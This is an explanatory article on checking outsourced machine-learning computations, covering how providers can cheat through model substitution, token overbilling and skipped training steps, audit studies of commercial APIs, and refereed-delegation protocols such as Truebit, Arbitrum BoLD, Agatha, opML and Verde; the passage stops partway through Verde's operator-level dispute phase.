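# Refereed delegation and random audits for checking outsourced machine-learning computations

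## Paying for a computation one cannot check

Refereed delegation and random audits are two methods for checking machine-learning computations that a client pays a provider to run on machines the client never sees. Both aim to give the client good grounds for relying on a result without repeating all the work, and without a cryptographic proof, which is possible in principle but takes a great deal of computation to produce. In refereed delegation, several providers do the same task, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement by recomputing one small step. In a random audit, someone recomputes a small sample of the results, and a provider caught cheating loses a deposit.

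Clients have this problem because large neural networks need hardware that few of their users own. Some outsource inference, which means running a finished model on a new input, as when a chatbot replies to a question. Others outsource training, in which a provider slightly adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) over many thousands of steps until its outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning is a shorter training run that starts from an existing model. The client gets back text or a file of weights and can't tell how it was produced just by looking at it.

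### How a provider can cheat

The simplest fraud at inference is to run a cheaper model than the client ordered. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list several possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family (8 billion weights in place of 70 billion), a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant, or the right model after quantization, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits each. Quantization appeals to a dishonest provider because it saves memory and often time while changing the answers only a little. A provider may also switch models for reasons other than profit, such as when its machines are overloaded and it reroutes requests to a less busy variant without telling anyone.

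A provider can also save money on training by skipping steps. A provider paid for 10,000 steps can stop after 7,000 and deliver weights that perform somewhat worse than they should. The client has no second run to compare them with and may well blame the data.

Providers can also cheat by overbilling. They usually charge by the token, a word fragment that language models read or write, and some models write long stretches of reasoning that the client pays for but never sees. In *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish naive inflation, where the provider reports more hidden tokens than the model produced, from adaptive inflation, where the provider pads the reasoning with filler. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMMACULATE* that a false count leaves no trace in the answer.

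Finally, a provider can deliberately return a wrong answer. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertising system that relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent products so that similar products have similar lists. A provider who tampers with the embeddings can steer ads toward irrelevant products.

Most of these frauds are the work of a lazy cheat, who wants to save computing costs. The saving on one request, Δ, cannot exceed the cost of serving it, so a lazy cheat must cheat on many requests to save much. A targeted cheat wants one particular wrong answer, and the gain G from that answer outside the transaction may be far larger than the price of the computation. Random checks are much less likely to catch a targeted cheat. If a client re-runs a random 1% of results, a provider who cheats once has a 0.99 chance of escaping every check, compared with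 about 0.00004 for one who cheats on 1,000 requests. Guo and colleagues designed their auditing scheme for dishonest providers who misbehave on at least 10% of requests, which excludes the targeted cheat.

### What audits of commercial services have found

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested many commercial endpoints, each an address where one seller offers one model. The results depend heavily on the seller.

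Outright substitution of one model for another looks rare on an open marketplace. Parikh (*Forty Questions*, 2026) sent 96 requests such as "Name a bird" to 94 models, asked for one-word replies, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Forty answers were then enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, Parikh sent the same requests, four times each, to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many competing providers. The endpoints advertised 13 open models, whose weights anyone can download. The answers matched the advertised model at 92 of the 96 endpoints.

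One of the four exceptions was almost certainly a substitution. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers so unlike Maverick's that Maverick ranked 91st of 94 candidates. In two replies out of three, the model gave its name as Google's Gemma 4. The provider billed 20, 43 and 24 input tokens for three test messages, which exactly matches Gemma 4's counts; Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The provider replied that the endpoint served Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Six days after Parikh reported the finding, the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. Another exception, sold as Kimi K2.5, behaved like that model with its reasoning switched off, though the test cannot distinguish this from the older Kimi K2. The other two remain unresolved, and one of them is the developer Mistral's service for its own model.

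Resellers of closed models did far worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go, and found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of them. They tested 24 endpoints from three such resellers with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its characteristic replies. At 11 of the 24, the tool matched the replies to a model other than the advertised one. On a testbed where the researchers knew which model was running, the same tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions, so its errors cannot account for 11 mismatches. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave replies like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

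In that study, however, four of the 11 mismatches point to a larger or newer model than the client ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would not save the reseller money. The tool also identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's average accuracy there on medical examination questions was 37%, against 84% through Google's official service. The identity test did not detect whatever was badly wrong with those endpoints.

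Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. They trained classifiers on replies from the official services, then measured what share of 275 replies per model the classifier attributed to the advertised model. For GPT-5, the official service scored 97%, and the gateways ranged from 13% to 97%. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged what their published prices implied, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on the limits of a model's knowledge, which flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at relay services, six of them sold as Claude.

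There is also evidence of padded answers. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent each question twice, once plain and once with added encouragement to answer at length. A model already under a hidden instruction to write long answers has little room to lengthen them further, so a small increase is suspicious. Their test flagged 7 of 15 live services. In controlled trials, it had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false alarm rate below 2%. Their definition of padding covers any undisclosed intervention that lengthens the output, including one the provider sincerely believes improves it, so a flag does not necessarily mean fraud.

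Most of this evidence is open to the same doubt, because an outsider sees only a difference in behaviour, and honest providers differ too. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) scanned 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message. Some providers had added a hidden system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's message. To test the effect on audits, the researchers ran 15 trials on five models, changing only the system prompt and not the weights. Model Equality Testing, a statistical comparison of output texts, wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 trials. For three of the five models, adding a single space was enough to cause this error. A second text-based test failed in 8 trials, and the researchers' own test, which examines the software tools a model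 chooses to call, failed in one.

In an often-cited earlier study, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used their Model Equality Testing method to flag 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints. The flagged endpoints produced text that differed statistically from the reference, but that does not establish how many of them ran a different model.

Subtle cheating is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about what guessing would achieve. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results with a newer test against a provider who swaps the model on only 10% of requests. The test had a detection probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with false-alarm rates of up to 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints.

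Honest mistakes can look just like fraud. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a drop in the quality of its model Claude between August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs, and says that Anthropic never lowers quality because of demand. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer set up the open model Kimi K2 in good faith on vLLM, a common serving program, and got broken tool calls. In the same benchmark, the official service of Moonshot AI, the model's developer, had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that Moonshot now tests other companies' installations for such faults, including cache bugs and damage from quantization.

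A statistical flag is a good reason to change providers but a poor basis for taking a provider's deposit. Statistical tests also will not find one altered answer among a million. To justify taking a deposit or to catch a single altered answer, a checker has to hold the provider to one particular computation.

### The parts of a checking protocol

To check a language model's reply one has to know how it arises. The model first processes the whole prompt, all tokens in parallel. It then writes the reply one token at a time. For each new token it computes the logits, one number z_i for every token i in its vocabulary. The software turns them into probabilities,

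p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the temperature T controls how evenly the probability spreads, and draws one token at random according to these probabilities. That token joins the text and the next round begins. The random numbers come from a generator whose whole output follows from one starting value, the seed. So a checker who knows the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can in principle reproduce the reply. In practice tiny rounding differences between honest runs can tip a draw to another token, after which the two texts part ways. The checker does have one advantage. With the finished reply in hand, it can process prompt and reply together in parallel, which is usually much faster than writing the reply again.

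A commitment keeps a provider from changing its account afterwards. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Suppose a provider publishes

c = Hash(m ‖ r),

where m is the data, r is a long random number, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. Nobody can work out m from c, since r is unknown. But once the provider reveals m and r, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether m is what the provider fixed at the start. In Yao and colleagues' system, the provider commits in this fashion to the model's weights and structure, the input, the output, and details such as the type of hardware.

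If the provider publishes a single hash of a large file, a checker needs the whole file to verify one number in it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider hashes every item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an item belongs to the tree, the provider shows the item and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the checker recomputes the hashes along the path and compares the result with the published root. For about a million items, the proof needs 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

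Commitments make cheating provable, and deposits provide money to take from a provider who is caught. A provider posts a stake S before taking work. If the provider fails a check, the protocol takes a fraction α of the stake as a penalty F = αS, which is called slashing. A trusted company can hold the deposits and apply the rules, or a program can do this on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party controls it.

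Research on whether penalties deter cheating often uses two terms from game theory. A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do. Honest work would be dominant if a reliable auditor recomputed every result and the penalty exceeded any possible gain from cheating. A Nash equilibrium is a weaker condition, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose two providers lose their stakes whenever their answers differ. If one computes honestly, the other does best to do the same, so honesty by both is an equilibrium. But if one returns the output of some well-known smaller model, the other does best to return that output too. This is also an equilibrium, and both providers earn more from it because the smaller model costs less to run. Proving that honesty is an equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out a more profitable one in which both cheat.

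### Proofs, trusted hardware and majority votes

Three established techniques also address the client's problem, and their drawbacks explain the interest in disputes and audits. The strongest is a cryptographic proof of correct execution. The provider attaches to the result a proof that the client can usually verify with far less computation than running the task itself would take (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). According to Yao and colleagues, producing the proof with current systems is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary execution for realistic networks. Even two orders of magnitude would turn a one-cent answer into a one-dollar answer. According to Guo and colleagues, existing systems for language models also restrict the model to integer arithmetic, which modern graphics processors (GPUs) handle inefficiently.

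Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner and can certify which program it ran. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 GPU, which many clients would accept. However, among GPUs, only certain Nvidia chips offer the feature, and large providers also use other accelerators such as Google's TPUs. The client must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Yao and colleagues add the risk of side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

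The third technique needs no special equipment. The client gives the task to three providers and accepts the answer that at least two of them return. This triples the bill, and it fails if two of the three collude or take the same shortcut.

Refereed delegation gives the same computation to several providers, as a majority vote does, but needs only one of them to be honest, because the referee looks for the step where their computations diverge instead of counting votes. A cheaper variant, optimistic verification, pays a single provider and accepts the result unless someone disputes it within a set time. Both methods treat a difference between two runs as a sign that somebody cheated, and it is unclear how well they work when two honest runs differ in their last digits.

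Random audits cut the cost in a different way: they check only a few results and rely on the penalty to deter cheating on the rest. This could plausibly deter someone who cheats to avoid doing the work. It is much less clear how large a stake would deter someone who needs to cheat only once, or why auditors would keep checking when they rarely find anything.

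## Refereed delegation and how a weak referee finds the first wrong step

Refereed delegation grew out of a question in complexity theory about how much a weak judge can learn from two powerful parties who contradict each other. Feige and Kilian studied such games in 1997, though Kong, Peikert and colleagues note in *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) that their version put a heavy burden on the honest player. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) gave a protocol efficient enough for ordinary programs.

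In the refereed delegation model, a client gives the same program and input to two or more providers. The client must get the correct output as long as at least one provider follows the protocol, no matter what the others do, including colluding. The client must also do far less work than running the program. The protocol works for any efficiently computable function, and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the number of program steps. Its one cryptographic assumption is that a dishonest provider can't find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

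### From a disagreement to a single step

A running program passes through a sequence of machine states. A state is everything the machine needs in order to continue, namely the contents of its memory and its place in the program. Let S_0 be the state with the program and input loaded, and let F be the rule that carries out one instruction. Then S_i = F(S_{i−1}), and the last state, S_n, contains the result. The protocol runs as follows:

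1. Each provider runs the program and sends the result with a hash of the final state. If all providers agree, the client accepts the result.
2. If two providers disagree, the referee (often the client itself) asks both for a hash of the state halfway through the disputed stretch. This hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the machine's memory.
3. If the two halfway hashes match, the dispute moves to the second half of the stretch. If they differ, it moves to the first half. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the stretch is one instruction long.
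4. The providers now agree on some state S_{i−1} and disagree on S_i. They send the few memory cells that the instruction uses, with Merkle proofs that these cells belong to the agreed state. The referee carries out the instruction, updates the hashes along the affected paths, and compares the new root with both claims.

Suppose two providers disagree about the result of an eight-step program. Their hashes match at step 4, differ at step 6 and match at step 5. The referee then recomputes only step 6.

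To prove that this works, let a_i and b_i be the two providers' claims about state i. The referee knows the input, so a_0 = b_0, and the providers dispute the final state, so a_n ≠ b_n. If agreement at each step always led to agreement at the next, they would also agree at step n. So there is some step i with a_{i−1} = b_{i−1} and a_i ≠ b_i. Since F has only one correct output for a given state, at least one provider got this step wrong. An honest provider never loses, because its claims about S_{i−1} and S_i are both true and the referee's recomputation confirms them.

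Halving always finds such a step, because it keeps the start of the stretch agreed and the end disputed. It may not find the first one, since a cheat's states can rejoin the honest ones and later diverge again, but any of these divergences is enough to expose the cheat. To find the earliest, the referee can have both providers commit in advance to a Merkle tree over the whole sequence of states, then move down the tree, always taking the leftmost branch on which they differ. Kong and colleagues use this method.

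With more than two providers, the referee settles disputes between pairs. Each dispute eliminates at least one liar and never an honest provider, so k providers need at most k − 1 disputes.

The referee can settle a dispute over a trillion steps by checking roughly ten kilobytes of data and executing one instruction. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, analyse a variant in which one party posts c evenly spaced hashes per round and the other names the first one it disputes. A computation of t steps then takes log t / log c rounds. For 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, this means 40 rounds by halving (c = 2) or 10 rounds with a 16-way split, since 16^10 = 2^40. With 32-byte hashes, the 16-way split doubles the total size of the posted hashes from 2,560 bytes to 5,120. By their formula, the final step needs about 5 kilobytes of proofs even if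 the machine has 2^40 bits (137 gigabytes) of memory.

The providers have more to do, because they have to save intermediate states or recompute them when a dispute starts, and hashing a large memory takes time. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum nevertheless built a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on live cloud servers. They reported in the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), that it was efficient for both sides.

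*Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation* (2011), by the same researchers, describes a protocol that needs only one exchange of messages and whose security does not depend on hash functions. But it covers only a restricted class of computations, roughly those that a highly parallel machine can finish in very few steps.

### Where the guarantee stops

If every provider returns the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Hiring more providers therefore helps only if it makes it more likely that at least one is honest. A client who hires ten providers is protected even if nine of them lie, but hiring two providers with the same owner gives no protection.

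The proof also requires F to have exactly one correct output. If two honest machines produce slightly different numbers from the same state, the referee will recompute the step, get one of the two numbers (or a third), and convict an honest provider. This is rarely a problem for ordinary integer programs but is a serious one for neural networks, so Verde, a version of the protocol for machine learning, relies on software that makes honest runs identical.

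Finally, a cheating provider who is about to lose can stop answering, so the referee must set deadlines and rule that whoever misses one loses. An honest provider with a broken connection would then lose too, so the guarantee holds only if honest messages arrive in time. An attacker who can delay other people's messages can win without sending a false hash.

### A blockchain as the referee

When the client is also the referee, the providers have to trust it not to declare a correct answer wrong and refuse to pay. A blockchain is a natural replacement as a weak referee, since nobody controls it alone and it has very little computing power. Teutsch, of the company TrueBit Establishment, and Reitwießner, of the Ethereum Foundation, estimate that the whole Ethereum network has about as much computing capacity as a smartphone, because every participating computer repeats every calculation.

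Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, uses a program on the blockchain (a smart contract) to collect the hashes, enforce the deadlines and recompute the last step. They arrived at the halving procedure independently but credit Canetti, Riva and Rothblum with discovering it first.

They illustrate the game with matrix multiplication, the most common operation in a neural network. A provider claims that A × B = C, and a challenger objects to one entry, c_ij, which should be the sum of the products a_i1·b_1j, a_i2·b_2j and so on. The challenger posts the running totals d_0, d_1, ..., d_n of this sum, and the referee first checks only that d_0 = 0 and that d_n differs from the provider's c_ij. The provider must then point to one total that doesn't follow from the one before. If C is right, there must be one, because correct totals would end at c_ij. The referee checks that step with a single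 multiplication, while multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assume that at least one of the providers the client hires is honest. Truebit uses optimistic verification, with one provider per task, so it instead needs someone to recheck the work unasked. Teutsch and Reitwießner don't think it's realistic to rely on an honest, unpaid volunteer, so Truebit plants deliberate errors and pays whoever finds them. Eight years later, *Looking for Attention* (2025) makes a similar criticism of newer systems, arguing that research has made disputes faster and cheaper but the systems still assume that an attentive checker will start one.

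Truebit also assumes that nobody can keep a particular message off the blockchain. Teutsch and Reitwießner warn that if someone could suppress challenges, the contract might accept bogus results. In *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts*, Avizheh, Nabi and Safavi-Naini (2024) define a formal security model that accounts for the contract's weaknesses as a referee, prove protocols secure in it for two and for n providers, and test an implementation on Ethereum.

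### Arbitrum and disputes with many parties

The most practical experience with refereed delegation comes from payments, not machine learning. Arbitrum, built by the company Offchain Labs, is an optimistic rollup, which means it processes transactions away from Ethereum and posts only the claimed outcome there. Anyone who posts a claim also posts a stake. *BoLD* (2024), by Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues at Offchain Labs, describes the dispute game that Arbitrum launched with in 2020, what was wrong with it, and its replacement.

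The original game is close to the 2011 protocol. The defender of a claim posts a hash of the halfway state, the challenger picks the half to dispute, and they repeat this until the defender has to prove a single instruction to Ethereum. To prevent either side from stalling indefinitely by not responding, each has a chess clock that runs only during its turn. Each clock has to allow several hours for the party's moves, plus the longest total time an attacker might block messages to Ethereum. Alvarez and colleagues conservatively put this blocking time at about a week, so a single game can last about two weeks if both clocks run down.

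An honest party wins every game it plays. But parties commit only to the final state, so when there are many parties, a dishonest one can back the true final state and then lose on purpose by posting a false halfway state. Honest parties cannot reliably recognise one another, so each must put up its own stake and defend the true final state separately.

An attacker can use this to cause long delays. Suppose the attacker controls N parties. One posts a false claim, and the other N − 1 back the true one. Arbitrum's original rules let each party play only one game at a time. If the attacker can influence the order of messages on Ethereum, it can have the liar play the accomplices first, and each accomplice loses as slowly as the clocks allow. The delay is roughly 2N challenge periods (the time on one clock), at a cost of N stakes. With ten parties and one-week clocks, that is about 20 weeks.

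Letting everyone play at once removes the delay, but M honest parties facing N dishonest ones must then put up M stakes and play M·N games. Ten honest parties facing 50 attackers would have to play 500 games. The honest parties get their stakes back at the end, but an attacker may hope that they run out of money first. Because of the delay attack, Offchain Labs let only a fixed list of a little over ten well-known parties take part.

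BoLD fixes this by having each party post the root of a Merkle tree over the entire sequence of states. Barring a hash collision, only one pair of half-roots combines into a given root, so a correct claim can split only into correct smaller claims. An accomplice can no longer back a correct claim and then split it incorrectly. Honest parties can build on any correct move, no matter who made it or why, and the correct claim needs only one stake.

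BoLD also replaces the chess clocks with a timer on each claim. The timer runs while no rival claim contradicts that claim. The contract combines the timers of large and small claims to decide which original claim wins. Alvarez and colleagues prove that the dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attacker posts. The proof assumes that Ethereum eventually processes every message correctly, that the attacker can block messages only up to the allowed total, and that at least one honest party takes part.

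In exchange for this speed, honest parties must advance fees that grow in proportion to the number of false claims. Cartesi, a rival system, runs a knockout tournament between claims, so those fees grow only with the logarithm of that number, but each round takes time. Against eight false claims and with one-week clocks, Alvarez and colleagues calculate a worst case of five weeks for Cartesi and two for BoLD. They are comparing their own product with a competitor's, and they had to add the clocks to Cartesi's design because its published description does not cover blocked messages. Still, the arithmetic is easy to follow, since a tournament of nine claims needs four rounds.

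Hashing every state is also too slow for long computations. For a program of 2^55 steps, BoLD can first settle the dispute over checkpoints 2^25 steps apart, which takes 2^30 hashes, and then over the states within the disputed gap, which takes another 2^25. Arbitrum uses three levels. According to its *Overview of BoLD*, the parties first find the disputed block of transactions, then a large step within it, and eventually a single instruction. Each level needs new stakes, which gives an attacker another chance to drain the honest side's funds. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can force attackers to spend ten times as much as the defenders.

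Offchain Labs switched BoLD on for its two main networks on 12 February 2025, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025). Arbitrum's documentation says that anyone has seven days to dispute a claim, and that resolving the dispute takes up to seven more, provided that an honest party can afford to take part. Taking part can be expensive, since the bonds that Arbitrum proposed for taking one dispute to the end total 1,110 ETH (Ethereum's currency), though honest parties may pool their money and get it back if they win.

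The code can also contain bugs that break the guarantees proved for the protocol. Before the launch, Code4rena's *Arbitrum BoLD Findings & Analysis Report* (2024) listed a serious bug that let a dishonest claim inherit time from an honest claim's timer, so the contract could have confirmed a false result.

A client buying answers from a language model could not wait two weeks for each one. Most of that time, however, is a safety margin in case messages are blocked on a public blockchain. A client who settles disputes over an ordinary connection could set much shorter deadlines, but providers would have to trust the client again.

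### Two providers who both want to cheat

All these protocols need an honest party. Kong and colleagues remove this requirement in their minimal refereed mechanism, which assumes only that two providers, Alice and Bob, each want to maximise their own profit.

Both providers run the program and privately send the client the answer, the number of steps t, and the root of a Merkle tree over all states. If the two reports match, each provider receives d_1 = M(t) + b, where M(t) is the cost of doing t steps and hashing them, and b is a small profit. If the reports differ, the referee searches for the first step where the two computations diverge. A winner receives d_2 = 2(M_c + M_ap) + 2b, where M_c is the maximum cost of the honest computation and M_ap is the maximum cost of answering the referee's questions. A loser receives nothing.

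Suppose the computation costs 100, the dispute costs 1, and b is 10. Then d_1 is 110 and d_2 is 222. If both providers work honestly, each makes a profit of 10. If they agree on the same made-up report, each makes up to 110. But if Alice breaks the agreement, does the work and wins the dispute, she makes 222 − 101 = 121 and Bob gets nothing. Bob has the same incentive, so the agreement does not hold.

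Their main theorem covers every such program. If the hash function is strong enough for the size of the computation, there is a b for which both providers compute honestly in every Nash equilibrium. This rules out the more profitable equilibrium in which both run the same cheaper model. In equilibrium, the client only has to check that the two reports are equal. Even in a dispute, the referee's time and memory grow only as log S + log T for a computation with T steps and S memory cells.

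The assumptions are demanding, though. The providers may talk to each other, but they must have no way to make a binding agreement to share the money. In the example, two providers with the same owner would make 220 together by cheating and at most 121 if one betrayed the other, so they would cheat. The client also pays for the computation twice, and hashing after every step raises each provider's work by a factor of about log S. Kong and colleagues suggest that a client with many tasks could save nearly half the cost by giving most of them to only one provider.

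Honesty is also not a dominant strategy. If Bob stops after step i and reports that state as the answer, Alice can stop after step i + 1 and still win the dispute, so the client would pay the large reward for a wrong answer. The theorem excludes this outcome only because Bob would not stop early if he expected Alice to exploit it.

### Choosing between two models

A referee may also want to know something that rerunning a computation cannot settle, such as which of two models is more accurate. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends refereed delegation to this question. In its example, a researcher is comparing two models that predict how proteins interact. The researcher can query both models, but finding the true answer for even one protein requires an expensive experiment.

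Two competing provers, one of them honest, help a learner choose between models h_0 and h_1. The loss L(h) is a model's average error against the truth f over a given distribution of inputs. The learner's choice h must satisfy

L(h) ≤ α · min(L(h_0), L(h_1)) + η

except with a small probability β. In other words, the chosen model may be worse than the better one by at most a factor α and an added margin η.

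The hard case is η = 0 when both models are very good. If they disagree on one input in a million, the learner would need about a million random inputs to see one disagreement. Inputs on which the models agree contribute equally to both losses, so only the disagreements can affect the choice. The provers help the learner draw a random sample from the disagreements alone, using a protocol that guarantees the right distribution even if one prover lies. The learner needs on the order of 1 + 1/ε² such inputs to choose a model whose loss is within a factor 1 + ε of the better model's loss.

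That would still require many experiments, so the learner asks the provers for the true answers. If their reports conflict, the learner needs only one small check, as in the dispute over a computation. It picks one answer on which they disagree and does that experiment itself. The result shows which prover lied, and the learner accepts the other prover's remaining answers.

When all inputs are equally likely and an answer is either right or wrong, this gives the factor 1 + ε with one query to the truth. The communication is (1 + 1/ε²) times a polynomial in d, the length of an input in bits. For other distributions and measures of error, the factor rises to 3 + ε. With only one prover, the learner would have to check the truth on almost every input to do comparably well.

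Most of the work falls on the provers, who may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with d if they know nothing about the models in advance. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman prove that no general protocol with η = 0 avoids this when the models are black boxes. For models whose code is open, they show only that a polynomial-time protocol would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for problems such as 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, and nobody has found such an algorithm. Provers can need far fewer queries if they already know something about a model's structure, such as that its output depends on only a few of the input bits.

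## Settling a dispute inside a neural network

In principle, the dispute game for ordinary programs also works for neural networks, since running a network is running a program. But this is difficult because each provider must be able to produce the machine state after any instruction the referee asks about, with a Merkle root over the whole memory.

A GPU has no such sequence of states, because it gets its speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, in an order that depends on the chip and the software. To get a definite sequence, a provider would have to run the network on a virtual machine, a simulated processor that carries out one instruction at a time. *Agatha* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimated that this slows three common image-recognition networks by a factor of 620 on average. At that rate, a network that normally takes a tenth of a second per image would need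 about a minute.

Memory is another problem. In *opML*, Conway, So and colleagues (2024) wanted to run a version of the language model LLaMA with 7 billion weights, which takes up about 26 gigabytes. The virtual machine they used for disputes can address at most 4 gigabytes.

### Agatha and opML

Both systems get around this by changing what counts as a step. Machine-learning software already represents a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplications. Each operator takes in tensors (arrays of numbers) and produces new ones. The graph has no loops, so the operators can be listed with each one after those whose results it uses.

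In Agatha, a system developed by Zheng and colleagues, the parties first play the dispute game over this list of operators. They compute each operator at full speed with ordinary software and hash only the results. Once they find the first operator they disagree about, they split it into single operations, such as additions and multiplications, and play a second game over those. A contract on Ethereum then recomputes the one operation still in dispute.

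Settling the dispute in two phases saves a great deal of memory. VGG16, the largest network tested, has 186 operators but 30 billion elementary operations, and recording every operation would take more than 600 gigabytes. Instead, the parties record the results of the 186 operators and then the contents of a single operator. Each round splits the dispute 32 ways, so six rounds are enough for a billion operations.

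Ethereum has no built-in arithmetic for floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions, so Agatha's contract imitates it with whole-number instructions. A dispute that runs to the end costs about as much as 86 ordinary Ethereum payments. Without a dispute, the cost is about three payments, and the neural network runs 3.0% slower than usual on average. But the three networks tested were small (VGG16 took up 133 megabytes), and Zheng and colleagues used quantized versions, which do most of their arithmetic in whole numbers, so that honest machines would agree exactly. They left training for future work.

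Conway and colleagues, of the company Hyper Oracle, applied a similar design to language models in a system called opML. Its first phase also runs over the graph, on ordinary processors or GPUs, and its second runs over the instructions of the virtual machine. The virtual machine starts with only a hash of the disputed operator's input and fetches each piece of data when an instruction needs it, so it never has to hold the whole model. opML uses a cryptographic proof only to show that the second phase starts from the state on which the first ended, because this check is too complicated for an Ethereum contract to do directly.

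According to Conway and colleagues, opML can run the 26-gigabyte LLaMA model on a PC with 32 gigabytes of memory and no GPU. However, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that the opML paper has no experiments to support the approach. They present their own dispute protocol for inference, in which two servers commit to the value of every neuron and the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the model's size.

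These protocols all deal with inference, where the weights stay fixed. Training changes every weight at every step. Allen and colleagues note that it also takes orders of magnitude more computation and memory than inference and is harder to do with quantized numbers. Gensyn, a company building a marketplace for computing power, says in *Verde Verification System In Production* that Agatha's whole-number format covers too narrow a range of values for training.

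### Finding the first wrong training step

Verde, which researchers at Gensyn and New York University introduced in 2025, handles training and fine-tuning as well as inference. It requires bitwise reproducible runs, which it gets from a software library called RepOps.

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples and the software measures its error. The backward pass computes the gradient g, which contains one number per weight and shows how the error would change if that weight changed. The optimizer then updates the weights. The simplest rule is

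w_new = w − η · g,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number chosen in advance. Many large models use a more elaborate rule called Adam, which also keeps two running averages for each weight. A provider then has to carry three numbers per weight from one step to the next. These numbers make up the training state.

Verde's first phase finds the first step after which the two providers' states differ. During the original run, each provider saves the training state at N evenly spaced checkpoints and hashes each one. If the final results differ, the referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Both providers then rerun training from the previous checkpoint, where the hashes match, to that one, this time with N checkpoints in between. They repeat this until the interval is a single step.

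In a job of n steps, the first rerun covers n/N steps, the second n/N², and so on. The total is less than

n/N + n/N² + n/N³ + ... = n/(N − 1).

Each provider therefore reruns at most 1/19 of the job (5.3%) with 20 checkpoints per level, and at most 1/99 (just over 1%) with 100.

Saving more checkpoints reduces rerunning but takes more storage. The estimates below assume the Adam optimizer and 4 bytes per number. The last column also assumes that a provider hashes 2 gigabytes per second, roughly what one modern processor core can do.

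| Weights in the model | One checkpoint | 20 checkpoints | 100 checkpoints | Time to hash one checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 12 GB | 240 GB | 1.2 TB | 6 seconds |
| 8 billion | 96 GB | 1.9 TB | 9.6 TB | 48 seconds |
| 70 billion | 840 GB | 16.8 TB | 84 TB | 7 minutes |

The hashing times are underestimates because Verde's hashes also cover the step's intermediate results, but a provider can spread the work over many cores. According to *Verde*, Gensyn's announcement of the protocol, storing and hashing checkpoints is a light burden for providers. That seems fair for a model with a billion weights, but less so for one with 70 billion. For large models, 20 checkpoints are probably better than 100, because providers need the storage on every job but rerun steps only in a dispute.

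Saving the state after every step would make the first phase unnecessary but take far too much space. In their paper on *OVIG*, a different system for checking training, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) calculate the storage for a fine-tuning job on the open model Qwen3. Keeping the evidence for every step would take 90.6 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), while keeping it for every 2,000th step would take 46.5 gibibytes.

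### Finding the operator

After the first phase, the providers agree on the state before some step but disagree on the state after it. One step of a large model can contain thousands of operators, so the second phase looks for the first operator on which they differ. It uses an extended graph that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update.

Both providers rerun the step and write a record for each operator. The record lists the operator, where its inputs come from, where its outputs go, and a hash of every input and output tensor. Each provider then hashes each of its records and sends the referee the full list of hashes, which takes up only 160 kilobytes for 5,000 operators.

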